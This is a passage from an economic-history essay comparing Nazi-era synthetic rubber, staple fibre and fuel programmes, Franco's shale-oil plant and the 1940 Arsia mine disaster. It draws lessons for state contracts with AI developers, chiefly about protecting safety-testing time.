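But in 1940 the commissioner cut the price by 70 marks per 100 kilograms, more than Schkopau had saved, so the gap between the official price and the plant's costs shrank from 84 marks to 66. Streb argues that the prospect of further cuts gave IG Farben even more reason to economise, since a firm that did nothing would lose its profit. That is true if the commissioner would have cut the price anyway. But if he cut it because he could see that costs had fallen, the firm had a reason to save slowly or hide its savings.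 After 1940 the price held steady while costs kept falling, and by early 1944 the gap had widened to 92 marks.

It is also uncertain how much of that gap the company could keep. The cost figures come from Schkopau, the plant covered by the 1937 contract, while the agreements without guarantees covered later plants. If IG Farben still had to hand over surpluses at Schkopau, its reward for a saving there was closer to 5 marks than to 52.

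### Costs and output

Streb compared unit costs from the first year each country produced Buna S on an industrial scale, which was 1939 in Germany and 1943 in the United States.

| Year of mass production | Schkopau (marks per 100 kg) | American average (cents per pound) | American average if all butadiene had come from oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1939 / 1943) | 216.22 | 35.50 | 14.22 |
| Second (1940 / 1944) | 164.23 | 30.70 | 14.61 |
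| Third (1941 / 1945) | 159.65 | 23.10 | 14.34 |
| Sixth (early 1944 / 1948) | 137.57 | 13.60 | 13.60 |

American costs fell by 62 per cent, against 36 per cent at Schkopau, but most of the American fall came from a switch to cheaper butadiene rather than from the rubber plants themselves. Butadiene was the bottleneck of the American programme, and existing factories could make it from grain alcohol much sooner than new ones could make it from oil, though at about four times the cost. Oil-based butadiene accounted for only some 18 per cent of Buna S production in 1943, but for all of it by 1948. The last column of the table gives Streb's estimate of what American rubber would have cost if the butadiene had come from oil from the start, which hardly changes over time.

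Schkopau did not change its raw material in this way, so Streb concludes that most of its saving came from better management of the plant and its suppliers. His most direct evidence is that the plant's spending on butadiene per unit of rubber fell by 8 per cent between early 1941 and late 1943, while the cost of a unit of butadiene fell by only 3 per cent. The workers must therefore have been wasting less of it.

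Some of the saving probably had nothing to do with contracts. Two-thirds of the fall in costs came in the first year, when Schkopau's output rose from about 20,000 to 35,000 tonnes, and a plant running nearer to its capacity spreads its fixed costs over more rubber. But output at the average American plant almost quadrupled between 1943 and 1944, and costs there, with butadiene held constant, did not fall. Either higher output did little to reduce costs, or the American operators did not pursue the possible savings because they had no reason to. Data from one German plant and an American average cannot show which explanation is right.

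Forced labour is another possible cause. Streb notes that nobody had established how much German firms reduced their costs by using concentration-camp prisoners and other slave workers. Some of the 36 per cent might therefore come from coercion, and a contract with a willing workforce could not reproduce that part.

The Americans produced far more synthetic rubber than the Germans. They made 3,781 tonnes of Buna S in 1942, 185,175 in 1943 and 730,914 in 1945. German production reached 110,569 tonnes in 1943, seven years after building began at Schkopau, and exceeded the country's own consumption. Some historians credit the American effort to wartime patriotism. Streb adds that managers and workers also wanted to protect their own plants, since they expected the government to close many of them once natural rubber returned, and the best way to save a plant was to outproduce the rest.

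The two governments did not choose their contracts at random, which weakens the comparison more than the small number of cases does. The Americans used cost-plus terms because they were in a hurry and firms would not invest, and both conditions would have made costs hard to control under any contract. Field (2023), in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, finds that productivity fell sharply across American manufacturing between 1941 and 1945, mainly because factories had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products. Compared with that decline, flat costs at the rubber plants look less like a failure.

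The German programme may have been under less pressure than its reputation suggests. According to Schmelzing (2017), in *Did Raw Material Shortages Decide World War Two?*, historians have lacked reliable figures for Nazi Germany's raw materials, and the country's rubber supplies were comfortable from December 1941 to May 1944. If so, the managers at Schkopau had room to consider costs while the Americans had to focus solely on tonnage.

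### The American patent pool

To take part in the American programme, a company had to transfer the rights to its rubber patents to the Rubber Reserve Company, which licensed them to every other operator without charge. The big tyre companies also exchanged technical information through a committee. IG Farben did not have to share its patents. As long as it met the state's demand for rubber, it could expect to remain the only producer in Germany and to keep its inventions to itself.

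The American arrangements were less open in practice than on paper. According to *Synthetic Rubber* (1959), a study by the economist Robert Solo for a US Senate committee, patents on making Buna S itself were free, but butadiene and styrene came under separate agreements. Under these, the government paid each producer a fixed royalty of an eighth of a cent per pound, and the companies divided the money according to whose processes they used. A producer kept its royalty if it used its own process but had to share it if it adopted a rival's better one, and the saving went to the government, which was paying the costs anyway. Companies therefore had a small financial reason to avoid one another's improvements.

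Requests for information about butadiene and styrene went through a single technical adviser, who also arbitrated patent disputes and directed a research institute in Pittsburgh part-time. Companies could request only information they already knew existed. Solo found that the exchange worked well enough among a few large firms but badly for newcomers.

He was equally critical of how the government paid for research. It reimbursed companies for what they spent regardless of the results, so there was "no financial premium on accomplishment, no financial loss through failure". Streb describes how the companies responded by making small improvements to the recipe for Buna S, which were hard for others to copy because they depended on the skill of particular employees. The companies also used the government's money to equip their laboratories for the competition they expected after the war.

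IG Farben's researchers went further. American investigators who followed the army into Germany in 1945 found three important lines of work:

- Cold rubber: American plants took 12 hours to make Buna S at 50°C. IG Farben's laboratories had done it in 12 hours at 10°C, which gives a better rubber for tyres, or in less than an hour at 40°C.
- Oil-extended rubber: the Germans had learned to stretch Buna S with mineral oil, which made it cheaper and easier to process.
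- Synthetic "natural" rubber: IG Farben's scientists had concluded that only a rubber with the same molecular structure as the natural kind would do for heavily loaded tyres, though they had not yet made one.

Carl Marvel, an American chemist who took part in the investigations, said that much of the US government's later rubber research followed these leads. American firms turned all three into products. Streb argues that the firms' success proves they had been competent all along, and that during the war they held back promising research until they could again profit from exclusive patents.

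The dates only partly support Streb. Exclusive patents returned in the summer of 1955, but he records that an American company was manufacturing cold rubber in 1948 and another was making oil-extended rubber in 1951, when the sharing rules were still in force. Of the three, only synthetic natural rubber arrived in 1955, and it depended on catalysts that the German chemist Karl Ziegler had developed in the meantime. IG Farben had also been studying synthetic rubber since 1926, while most of the American operators had only just learned to make Buna S, so the Americans would probably have been behind under any patent law. Free sharing probably discouraged ambitious research, but there is much less evidence that firms concealed finished inventions.

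A government seeking rapid AI self-sufficiency might create a similar pool by requiring its frontier developers to share their training methods with one another. The rubber programme suggests this would help weaker firms catch up but give stronger ones less reason to fund the next advance. It would not necessarily make AI research more open to outsiders, since the American pool served only the companies in the programme. The case also provides little evidence about sharing incident reports, because a developer that discloses an accident may damage its reputation but does not give up an invention it could have sold.

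### Quality that a contract cannot specify

Streb lists lower spending on repairs among the savings at Schkopau. This could mean that the machinery was breaking down less often, or that managers were putting off maintenance. Putting off maintenance saves the firm money, but someone else may have to pay for it later.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, set out the general problem. They ask when a government should hire a private contractor and when it should use its own employees. In their model, the person running a service can put effort *e* into cutting costs. This saves an amount *c(e)* but also lowers quality by an amount worth *b(e)*, in ways that the contract does not forbid because nobody could list them all beforehand. If we measure effort in money, society is best served when the last unit of effort, which costs 1, brings a net benefit of 1:

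*c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*

A private contractor keeps the saving and does not bear the loss of quality, so it goes on cutting until *c′(e) = 1*. Each further unit of effort saves less than the one before, and society would want the contractor to stop sooner, once the saving no longer covers both the effort and the lost quality. A government employee needs permission to make the same cuts, and the government considers the loss of quality before agreeing. But the employee has less to gain from good ideas, and so produces fewer of them. In the model, contractors are always cheaper, but their quality may be better or worse.

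Hart and colleagues apply this mainly to prisons. One of their examples is an immigrant detention centre in New Jersey, whose operator won the contract with a low bid based on low wages. The contract specified what types of worker the company should hire, but still allowed it to employ guards whose previous job had been watching goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

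The model does not deal with the choice between fixed-price and cost-plus contracts, but its reasoning extends to it. Suppose that a contractor keeps a share *s* of whatever it saves. It will then stop cutting when *s* × *c′(e) = 1*. Under a fixed price *s* is 1, with the German bonus it is 0.1, and under cost-plus it is zero, so the contractor makes no effort to save. Combining this with the condition for society gives the best share:

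*s = 1 − b′(e)/c′(e)*

If the last mark saved lowers quality by 40 pfennigs' worth, the contractor should keep 60 per cent of its savings. The more the cuts harm quality, the closer the contract should be to cost-plus. This works only if the buyer can check the contractor's costs, as the German state could from Schkopau's accounts. Hart and colleagues assume that the buyer cannot check them.

They also assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the saving. This is reasonable for most services but doubtful for safety, where skipping a cheap test can allow a very expensive accident. In such cases the buyer should not reward the saving at all.

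Streb's comparison cannot test any of this, because he measured costs, output and inventions but not harm. Rubber may also be a poor place to look for hidden losses of product quality, since a buyer can measure how long a tyre lasts. Hart and colleagues make the same point about weapons, which a government can test against a written standard, and conclude that private firms should generally supply them.

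AI safety is partly the kind of quality that a contract cannot specify, though this is an inference and not a finding of either work. A ministry can require a developer to run a named set of tests before delivering a model. It would have much more trouble specifying how hard the testers should try to make the model misbehave, or how many days an engineer should spend on one strange result. Under a fixed-price contract, the developer keeps any money it does not spend on such work.

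*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) gives the inference some support. It examines a client that sends tasks to an AI provider and cannot tell whether a bad result came from chance or from the provider's use of a cheaper model. Some obvious remedies fail, such as threatening to leave without paying after the first failure, which gives the provider no reason to use the better model. Rare safety failures would be even harder to police this way, because a ministry might wait years for the first one.

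A cost-plus contract would remove an AI developer's temptation to save money on testing, since the state would reimburse the testers' wages, but the testers might still not get enough time. The American rubber companies earned their fee by the pound, so an operator that stopped its plant for an inspection could charge the inspection to the government but lost the fee on the rubber it did not make. A developer that earned a fee for each model it delivered, or each hour of computing it sold, would have the same reason not to pause for testing.

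Economists have suggested other ways to deal with contracts that cannot cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which applies this theory to making AI systems do what people intend, describes two. The parties can agree to renegotiate when they know more, or let a better-informed third party fill the gaps later. For a state buying AI, the second might mean paying for safety tests separately from the model and letting an independent evaluator, which neither rubber programme had, decide when the developer has done enough.

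## Protected industries followed over decades: artificial fibre and synthetic fuel

Schkopau's costs fell while currency controls kept most natural rubber out of Germany, so the plant did not need to be competitive with imports in those years. An industry built under protection needs to be competitive only when imports return, which may be many years later.

Economists call the case for such protection the infant-industry argument. A new industry may have high costs only because its managers and workers are still learning, and established producers can undersell it in the meantime. A state that holds off competition for a few years gives it time to catch up. John Stuart Mill accepted this argument in the nineteenth century, provided the industry could later survive without protection. The Irish economist Charles Bastable added a stricter condition, that the later gains must make up for what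 buyers lost while the industry was protected. Sceptics reply that protected firms tend to put more effort into keeping their protection than into cutting costs.

Scherner and Spoerer present German staple fibre as a counter-example, using the world market after 1945 as their benchmark. Synthetic fuel, which Germany and Spain both protected, turned out very differently.

### The National Fibre Programme

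Cotton and wool made up about a fifth of German imports by value in 1933. The next year, the government cut the foreign currency available to import them, which endangered jobs in textiles, the country's largest industrial employer. The economics ministry responded in summer 1934 with the National Fibre Programme, which aimed to raise staple fibre output from about 7,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. Officials thought fibre of the quality then available could replace no more cotton and wool than that.

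IG Farben and Vereinigte Glanzstoff, the German subsidiary of a Dutch group, dominated the fibre industry, and both already planned to expand. IG Farben forecast a German market of 20,000 tonnes and Glanzstoff one of 40,000, based on consumer surveys and the improvements they expected in the fibre. Both forecasts assumed normal trade, which the companies thought would soon resume. The state would not bear the risk of building more capacity than this, so the companies declined to build it. Officials threatened to set up competitors, but the two companies expected cotton imports to return before any newcomer had learned the business.

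In 1935 the government carried out its threat and had four regional firms founded, in Bavaria, Saxony, Silesia and Thuringia. Most of their capital came from the textile industry, mainly from spinning mills, which the ministry encouraged and sometimes pushed to invest. The mills also had their own reasons to invest, because they were short of fibre and shareholders received an option to buy it in proportion to their stakes. They needed a permit to invest in textiles but not in chemicals, and they could also escape their dependence on two powerful suppliers.

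The mills would not invest without state support. The government guaranteed loans for two-thirds of the capital, exempted the firms from direct taxes for five years and lowered their rail freight rates. It put tariffs on imported artificial fibre in 1935, and from 1936 it forced spinning mills to blend rising proportions of staple fibre into their yarn. In return the state chose the firms' chief executives and kept a say over their capacity until they had repaid the loans.

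It also replaced the cartel's price for staple fibre with an official one, based at first on the costs of the least efficient producer. That price fell by 18 per cent in August 1935, 11 per cent in September 1936 and 9 per cent in September 1937, or by about a third altogether. The newcomers could cover their costs at the start, but they had to learn quickly to keep doing so.

### Hiring the know-how

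The new firms needed more than money to make usable fibre, because much of the necessary skill was not recorded in any patent. The government asked IG Farben and Glanzstoff to guide the newcomers and admit them to a planned cartel. Both refused, knowing that this would slow their rivals. German law allowed the state to force a company to license its patents, but officials were reluctant to use this power. IG Farben did license one process for a wool substitute to the Thuringian firm in 1936, but the process was immature and the contract left out the exchange of experience that usually came with such licences.

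Officials therefore helped the new firms hire the two companies' current and former specialists, ignoring contract clauses that barred them from working for competitors. The companies' protests ended this during 1935, but by then the new firms had Richard Dörr, a chemist who knew IG Farben's fibre secrets and had been dismissed by the company in 1933. Dörr's planning office set up a laboratory and a pilot plant at Hirschberg in Silesia, where a rayon factory had closed in the Depression and experienced workers were easy to find.

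That autumn the four firms made the laboratory the core of a joint research company, the Zellwolle-Arbeitsgemeinschaft (ZWAG). Its members paid annual contributions, and it soon spent about as much on staple fibre research as IG Farben did. ZWAG trained workers, planned the factories to a standard design with room for expansion, and shared what each firm had learned with the others.

Scherner and Spoerer measure how fast the newcomers caught up by comparing three of them with Spinnfaser, a Glanzstoff plant of almost the same age that made the same standard fibre. The newcomers took about a year longer to reach a sizeable output at tolerable cost. Materials made up about 60 per cent of production costs, and inexperienced staff wasted material. The newcomers' material costs were still well above Spinnfaser's in 1937, but by 1939 the difference had almost disappeared.

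The Thuringian firm took longer. It was the only large supplier of its type of fibre, and officials regularly adjusted its price to its costs, so it had in effect a cost-plus contract. It kept using far more than the ideal kilogram of cellulose per kilogram of fibre until wartime rationing made it economise. The contrast with the three firms whose price was set in advance fits the evidence from the rubber contracts. But the Thuringian firm also had the least mature process, and had to apply it to beech pulp, which nobody had done before, so its pricing terms explain only part of the delay.

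ZWAG lasted only until 1939. The Silesian firm and several newer plants in which it held shares left in 1938 and formed a group called Phrix. The firm saw less point in cooperating with firms technically behind it, and Dörr and the firm's main shareholder wanted to build a large combine. By 1941 Phrix was spending about 4 million Reichsmarks a year on research and development, twice IG Farben's average for staple fibre. The American rubber companies could not have left their patent pool so easily, because sharing was a condition of taking part in the programme.

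A second wave of regional plants, founded from 1936, did much worse than the first. Several had to make their own cellulose from straw or pine by untested methods. Skilled workers had become scarce, and the official price no longer covered a new producer's costs. In 1940 the government made the older producers lend 7 per cent of their revenue to these plants without interest. At least some of the newer plants became more efficient during the war. However, the Phrix works at Wittenberge was using forced labour at the time, so its progress is poor evidence of what protection alone could do.

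### What the fibre cost, and which plants survived

German companies invested about 264 million Reichsmarks in staple fibre capacity between 1935 and 1939. In 1939 alone, the fibre saved the country 190 million Reichsmarks in foreign currency. At that rate, the investment would have paid for itself in about 17 months.

But a saving in foreign currency is not a profit, and the calculation omits the costs of running the plants, the taxes the state gave up and the losses of customers who had to accept inferior cloth. Foresters had to fell far more wood in 1936 than German forests could replace, partly to meet the demand for pulp. The calculation also omits the harm to workers from carbon disulfide, a poisonous chemical used in making the fibre. The programme may still have met Bastable's condition, but these two figures cannot establish that it did.

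Mill's condition is easier to check, though the war left fewer plants to check. Of nine regional plants in Scherner and Spoerer's list, six were in territory that became East Germany or Poland after 1945. Only Kelheim in Bavaria, Siegburg in the Rhineland and Lenzing in Austria ended up in market economies. Three plants are a very small sample, but at least the new borders determined which plants were in it, rather than the plants' own success.

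All three had a market at first. West Germany could again get cotton with few or no restrictions in the 1950s, yet its output of artificial fibres of all kinds grew by 8.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, slightly faster than the world's. Phrix, which had moved most of its managers and researchers west, was again making about a third of West Germany's wood-based fibre in the early 1950s. But it was slow to take up nylon and the other fully synthetic fibres. The chemical company BASF bought it in 1967, and 3,000 jobs disappeared when its factories closed in 1970 and 1971.

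Kelheim and Lenzing moved into synthetics in time, and later into special fibres for tampons, dressings and other hygiene products. IG Farben's successors and Glanzstoff all gave up staple fibre. When Scherner and Spoerer wrote, Kelheim and Lenzing were the last two European producers of viscose staple fibre, the standard kind.

Lenzing relied partly on the state. It was close to bankruptcy in 1945–46, with far more capacity than Austrian mills could use, and restarted because the government decided that it should. It was profitable by 1948, but public banks then shielded it from foreign takeovers until the 1990s. Its history is therefore clearer evidence that it could sell abroad at world prices than that it could do without the state.

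Only one of the two is still in business. Kelheim Fibres filed for insolvency in October 2025. Eurofound's *Kelheim Fibres, Bankruptcy in Germany* (2026) records about 400 job losses and reports that the company blamed higher energy and raw material costs, falling viscose prices and Asian competition. A possible investor withdrew at short notice, and according to Textination's *Kelheim Fibres closes operations as of 31 March 2026*, management chose that date to end operations.

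Lenzing still produces at its original site and has committed €23 million since November 2025 to making more fibre there for hygiene products and other nonwoven materials. But the Lenzing Group (2026) announced in July that it would phase out two other European plants, and it is gradually giving up standard viscose for textiles, the kind of product the Nazi government had wanted the factory to make. Kelheim's failure after 90 years is weak evidence about the policy of 1935, because few companies of any origin last that long.

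### German petrol from coal

The infant-industry argument fits synthetic fuel less well. In 1913 the German chemist Friedrich Bergius patented the first process for turning coal directly into liquid fuel, which worked by adding hydrogen (Gerali, 2019, *Synthetic Fuels*). The process was 20 years old when the government signed its petrol contract with IG Farben in December 1933. By then the company had learned most of what it set out to learn at Leuna, but oil had become too cheap for synthetic fuel to compete.

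The guaranteed price and sales protected the company from changes in the oil price but did not remove the cause of its losses. The policy did succeed in supplying Germany during the war. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The I. G. Farben Company Presents its Synthetic Rubber (“Buna”) (1936)*, synthetic fuel met about half of the country's petroleum needs between 1940 and 1944. A government might reasonably pay for such a supply as insurance against a blockade, though in this case it helped Germany wage a war of conquest.

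After the war, the synthetic fuel industry could not compete with imported oil. Plants in West Germany, such as Wesseling near Cologne, switched to refining crude. Leuna, in East Germany, continued to make fuel from brown coal into the 1950s, but in an economy largely closed to world prices.

### Franco's shale oil

Spain tried to make fuel from oil shale, a rock that gives off oil when heated. The programme belonged to the Instituto Nacional de Industria (INI), the state holding company that Franco's government founded in 1941 and at first intended to call the National Institute of Autarky. Its head, the naval engineer Juan Antonio Suanzes, wanted hydrocarbons reserved for the state. In January 1942 the government gave INI the exclusive right to set up shale-oil companies, and that November INI created the Empresa Nacional Calvo Sotelo (ENCASO) to build a plant at Puertollano, south of Madrid.

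The government justified ENCASO by the needs of defence and autarky, the lack of private companies able to do the work, and the wartime oil shortage. San Román's *El INI y la produccion sintetica de hidrocarburos* accepts only defence and autarky as reasons. Suanzes had conceived the project during the civil war, before the world war interrupted supplies, and a French-owned mining company, Peñarroya, had been distilling shale at Puertollano since 1918. But nothing in Peñarroya's record suggests that private enterprise could have supplied the country. By San Román's figures, its district produced 2,525 tonnes of oil in 1935, when Spain consumed about 700,000 tonnes of petroleum products.

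Construction began in 1943, and the planners expected production in 1947. They were relying on German technology, including IG Farben's. After Germany lost the war, Spain's isolation and shortage of foreign currency made it hard to buy machinery elsewhere. Franco opened the complex in May 1952, four years before it distilled any shale. San Román and Sudrià (2003), in *Synthetic fuels in Spain, 1942–66*, date normal production to 1957, by which time the shortages that had justified the project were over.

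*La modernización del sector petroquímico español. La construcción del oleoducto Málaga-Puertollano* (Heredia-Flores and Luque-Aranda, 2026) reports that ENCASO absorbed more than a third of INI's direct investment in the 1940s. By 1955 it had invested over 5,000 million pesetas and employed nearly 9,000 people, more than any other INI company. The shale plant produced about 950,000 tonnes of crude oils before it closed in 1966, roughly what Spain had used in 16 months of the mid-1930s.

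The quality was poor too. The distilling method had worked on German and American shale but was poorly suited to the local rock. Petrol was practically impossible to make, so the plant turned to diesel, at very high cost. Its lubricants were usable only when mixed with twice their volume of petroleum derivatives. ENCASO had to add far more imported petroleum to its shale oil than planned to keep the plant reasonably busy.

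INI's managers had known from the start that they could not justify the fuel on economic grounds, and had defended it as a guarantee of independence. By 1954 they were considering a conventional refinery on the same site. The complex was hard to abandon because it employed thousands of workers with no other employer nearby, and in 1961 the government approved the refinery. From 1965, Spain's most ambitious autarky project survived by refining crude oil from Africa and the Middle East, which arrived through a 267-kilometre pipeline from Málaga designed and laid by Italian companies.

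San Román and Sudrià blame state ownership without democratic control, which they think encourages economic adventurism. This probably explains why the project went on so long, but it explains less well why the fuel was uncompetitive. A privately owned company made synthetic petrol at Leuna in Germany, and it could not match the price of imported oil either. Lenzing became a successful exporter even though public banks held a dominant stake in it after the war.

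### Why fibre succeeded and fuel did not

The Spanish project had less access to know-how than either German one. The German fibre newcomers could recruit experienced people from the companies they were trying to catch up with, and test their methods in a pilot plant before building large plants. ENCASO depended on a foreign partner whose country was losing a war. ENCASO's exclusive rights also kept out potential rivals, whereas the German fibre policy added firms to a market that already had two strong ones. Peñarroya, the company with the most experience of Spanish shale, became ENCASO's rock supplier and quarrelled with it constantly.

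German synthetic petrol fared differently from staple fibre because of the gap between its cost and world prices, and how that gap was likely to change. IG Farben had plenty of know-how, so a lack of it cannot explain what happened to petrol. Staple fibre was getting cheaper and better in open economies too. World output rose from 3,900 tonnes in 1929 to 500,000 in 1939, and British and American companies were also investing in it. The German state sped up an industry that already had a future and changed who owned it. With synthetic petrol, the state was paying to sustain production against the trend of the world market.

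Fibre also had future markets that fuel lacked. Petrol from coal does the same job as petrol from oil, so it can compete only on price. Mills could blend staple fibre with cotton, and manufacturers could adapt it to uses for which cotton was unsuitable. Kelheim and Lenzing relied on such uses for decades after ordinary viscose had become a cheap commodity. Buna S was like fibre in this respect, since it suited car tyres well and is still in use.

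These cases cannot show how often protection succeeds. Scherner and Spoerer chose theirs because it contradicts the usual view that the Four-Year Plan's projects failed, and historians of Spain chose ENCASO because it was notorious. Anyone who starts with companies that still exist will find Lenzing and miss the shale plant. Calculating a success rate would require a list of all the industries that the German and Spanish regimes protected, including those that disappeared and that historians never studied.

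### State-backed chip and model makers

The fibre case contains a serious argument for state support, though none of these historians was writing about AI. Suppose two companies supply nearly all of a country's advanced AI chips and refuse to expand as fast as its government wants because they doubt demand will last. Their caution may make business sense but still leave everyone else short of chips. The government could guarantee loans to a new chip maker owned by its future customers, such as cloud companies, and give each owner a right to part of the output. A similar arrangement in Germany ended a profitable duopoly in five or six years.

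A new chip maker would find it harder to catch up than the fibre firms did. It could hire experienced engineers, but it would also need foreign machinery that export controls may keep out of reach, as Chinese chip makers have found. The established chip companies would also keep improving their products, whereas two of the fibre firms' rivals, IG Farben and Glanzstoff, stopped expanding their staple fibre capacity in the late 1930s, partly because they expected nylon-type fibres to matter more.

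Model makers may be closer to the fibre case, since much of their know-how moves with staff and some of it is published. A domestic model that does the same work as a foreign one, but less well, would resemble shale petrol and need support for as long as the foreign one was available. A model built for a language or an industry that foreign developers neglect might keep its customers after the support ended.

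A third chip supplier would make AI developers less dependent on the other two and have little direct effect on safety, but a third frontier developer would put more pressure on its rivals to shorten testing. A government that wanted the benefits of breaking a duopoly in models would therefore have to protect testing time separately. A falling official price, which made the fibre firms efficient, would add to the pressure because a developer could meet it by testing less.

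ZWAG's history suggests that newcomers will share their methods willingly while they are all behind, but that the best of them will leave once it would be teaching the others more than it learned from them. A state could require AI developers to keep sharing safety research and incident reports as a condition of its loans. But the Silesian firm repaid its government loan early, in 1938, and escaped much of the state's influence. If the obligations ended with the loan, the most successful developer would be free of them first, and its models might need the most scrutiny.

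## Accident and health records: what production drives did to safety

Figures for the cost, output and survival of protected industries leave out how the work affected workers, which accident and health records partly show. Some of the fullest records concern a coal mine at Arsia (now Raša, Croatia), on the Istrian peninsula, which Italy had annexed after the First World War. An explosion there on 28 February 1940 killed 185 men, making it the worst mining disaster in Italian history.

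### How output came first at Arsia

In 1935 the Italian government put the Istrian and Sardinian coalfields under a state company, the Azienda Carboni Italiani (ACaI), to supply as much domestic coal as possible. According to Stener's *Il sacrificio della vita sul lavoro ricordato ad Arsia* (2020), the railways and the navy complained about Arsia's high-sulphur coal but had to adapt their engines to burn it.

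Vorano (2019), in *L'archivio Augusto Batini*, uses the private papers of the mine's former director to show that the workforce rose from 1,216 in January 1934 to 7,563 in December 1938. Annual output roughly tripled over the same years and passed a million tonnes in 1939. A state commissariat for war production set the working hours, and the management defended Sunday work as necessary to produce at least 80,000 tonnes a month. Some men worked 28 or 29 days in a month. In January 1938, almost half the workers had been at the mine for less than a year.

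*Condizioni di lavoro e forme di assistenza* (Bišić Martinčić, 2024) describes how the pressure for coal affected safety. When war broke out in September 1939, a naval blockade stopped German coal ships from reaching Italy, and the government wanted even more coal from its own mines. The army was calling up skilled miners, and the company sought exemptions for its surface staff first. Crews dug only in the most profitable galleries. Injured workers said that for every thousand wagons of coal they sent up, they got back less than one wagon of timber to prop the roof, so they took props from other galleries.

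She dates the end of Sunday rest to the outbreak of war, but a memorandum in Vorano's collection shows that Sunday work had already been going on for more than two years by March 1938. The pressure therefore began with the autarky programme, and the war increased it.

Augusto Batini, a mining engineer, had run the mine since 1936. He opposed production in a rich section called Chamber 1 until the company had connected it to two more shafts for ventilation, propped it properly and installed pipes to wet the coal dust. Dry coal dust can explode when it is suspended in the air, and each blast raises more dust that can explode in turn. In February 1939 the company replaced Batini with Giustiniano Bechi Gabrielli, whose record included the drowning of 14 men at a lignite mine. Vorano attributes Batini's removal to his refusal to push output beyond what the mine could bear. Batini's former colleagues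 later wrote to him that the mine had stopped wetting the dust and that the new managers had done almost nothing to prepare Chamber 1 before working it hard.

The explosion happened in that chamber at 4.35 in the morning, half an hour before the end of the night shift, with 436 men underground. Carbon monoxide killed most of those who died. The source of ignition is still unknown. *Il dr. Giambattista Pillan* (Vorano, 2022) says methane and coal dust probably fuelled the blast, although one of Batini's correspondents insisted that the gas testers had found nothing for a long time. Police reports linked the disaster to safety measures being reduced for the sake of output. Bišić Martinčić accepts the link but calls it presumed, since neither the judicial inquiry nor the company's own established a cause.

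### Fewer injuries, more deaths

The accident registers for 1936 and 1937, as Bišić Martinčić reports them, allow a rough calculation of what the expansion did before the war.

| | 1936 | 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 4,676 | 5,840 |
| Coal (tonnes) | 735,610 | 882,259 |
| Injuries | 2,940 | 2,250 |
| Deaths | 13 | 21 |
| Injuries per 100 workers | 63 | 39 |
| Deaths per 1,000 workers | 2.8 | 3.6 |
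| Deaths per million tonnes | 17.7 | 23.8 |

Workers were much less likely to be injured in 1937 than in 1936, but more likely to die. When the Fascist unions complained in 1938 that their members were afraid, the management cited the falling injury rate without mentioning the deaths, and asked the unions whether the figures meant nothing to them.

Part of the fall may be due to underreporting of injuries. The prefect, the government's representative in the province, complained that injured men had trouble getting their jobs back, and that the company treated anyone who was ill for three months as having resigned. Miners therefore had a reason to hide injuries such as a crushed finger, although deaths would have been impossible to hide.

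The rise in deaths is less certain than the table suggests. Vorano counts 29 deaths in 1937, while another historian counts 31 among 6,370 workers. All three totals give a higher death rate than in 1936, but 13 of the deaths came from a single accident in September 1937. Carbon monoxide from a faulty blast killed nine men, and four more died the next night when they went to investigate without breathing equipment. Without that accident, the 1937 rate would be between 1.4 and 2.8 per thousand, which is not clearly higher than the 1936 rate.

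Deaths fell to 11 in 1938, although the autarky drive was at full strength that year. That is 1.9 per thousand even if we count only the 5,860 men who worked underground. In 1939, ten men died between 24 February and 13 April, soon after Batini's removal. The numbers are again small, but they fit the view that more people die in a production drive when the managers will not resist it.

### Warnings that reached everyone

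Officials had plenty of information about Arsia. The mine's doctor, Mario Diana, predicted a disaster in 1937 from the frequency of injuries and the hiring of untrained men. In March 1938 the prefect sent the company nine pages of complaints, calling the working regime unbearable and arguing that rested men would produce as much in six days as in seven. The war production commissariat had posted a Captain De Luca to supervise the mine, and he reported repeatedly during 1939 that conditions were getting worse. In September that year, 50 workers refused to go underground. Officials in Rome summoned the directors and reprimanded them in October, but left them in charge.

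The accident insurer, a state institute, did its job better than the others. In 1938 the company paid it 4 million lire, about 530 lire per worker, or roughly 32 shifts' pay for a miner. The next year the company asked for a reduction because injuries had become less frequent. The institute refused because injuries were becoming more serious and workers were losing more days, which it blamed on poor prevention and empty first-aid boxes. It also recommended emergency measures, which the management ignored. The insurer could keep the premium high, but it could not make the company spend money on safety or close a dangerous chamber.

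Bišić Martinčić gives a mixed account of the inspectors. She writes that the mining office in Trieste cared more about the mine's earnings than the miners' lives, but also that an incorruptible engineer, Luigi Vitagliano, ran the government's mining office from 1936 and inspected the mine soon after he arrived. Labour inspectors came in December 1939 to correct faults in the first-aid equipment. They also recommended applying the piece rates more strictly, which would have made the men work faster. Their instructions evidently covered both safety and output, so it is too simple to describe them as "captured".

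The workers did not trust the unions to speak for them. The company paid the provincial Fascist union 12,000 lire a year to cover the coal allowance it owed to sick workers. It should have paid 24,000, at half a lira for each of some 4,000 sick days a month, and the workers never received even the 12,000. Yet the same union, though compromised, had written the complaint behind the prefect's memorandum of 1938. Because the union could not call a strike, the company lost nothing by rejecting the complaint.

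After the explosion the authorities played down the news without hiding it completely. The official agency announced 60 dead, and the Gisborne Herald's *Forty-Six Killed* (1940) gave a lower figure in New Zealand on 1 March. These first figures are poor evidence of concealment, because rescuers had recovered only about 50 bodies by 9 p.m. on the day of the disaster. The following weeks provide stronger evidence. On 7 March a local newspaper printed Mussolini's praise for the rescue effort but nothing about the cause. The party then replaced officials in Pola, the provincial capital, who had called for action against the mine's managers, and nobody was punished. Vorano infers that the people who had appointed those managers did not want to admit their mistake.

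Much of this account comes from letters to Batini, the dismissed director, from friends and former colleagues, many of whom hoped he would return. One engineer who had stayed at the mine did not share his fears about Chamber 1. Batini had also been in charge during the accident of September 1937, and a court had cleared him and three colleagues. His papers alone would not prove that his successors were to blame, but the insurer's findings and the prefect's complaints, which date from before the explosion, describe the same neglect.

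### Mines under other governments

Coal mines exploded in democracies too. The explosion at Gresford in north Wales in September 1934 killed 266 men, more than died at Arsia. Gresford was a privately owned mine, not part of a self-sufficiency programme, in a country with free unions, an independent press and a long-established mines inspectorate. The public inquiry heard evidence of bad ventilation and invented air measurements. The courts convicted the manager only of failing to keep proper records.

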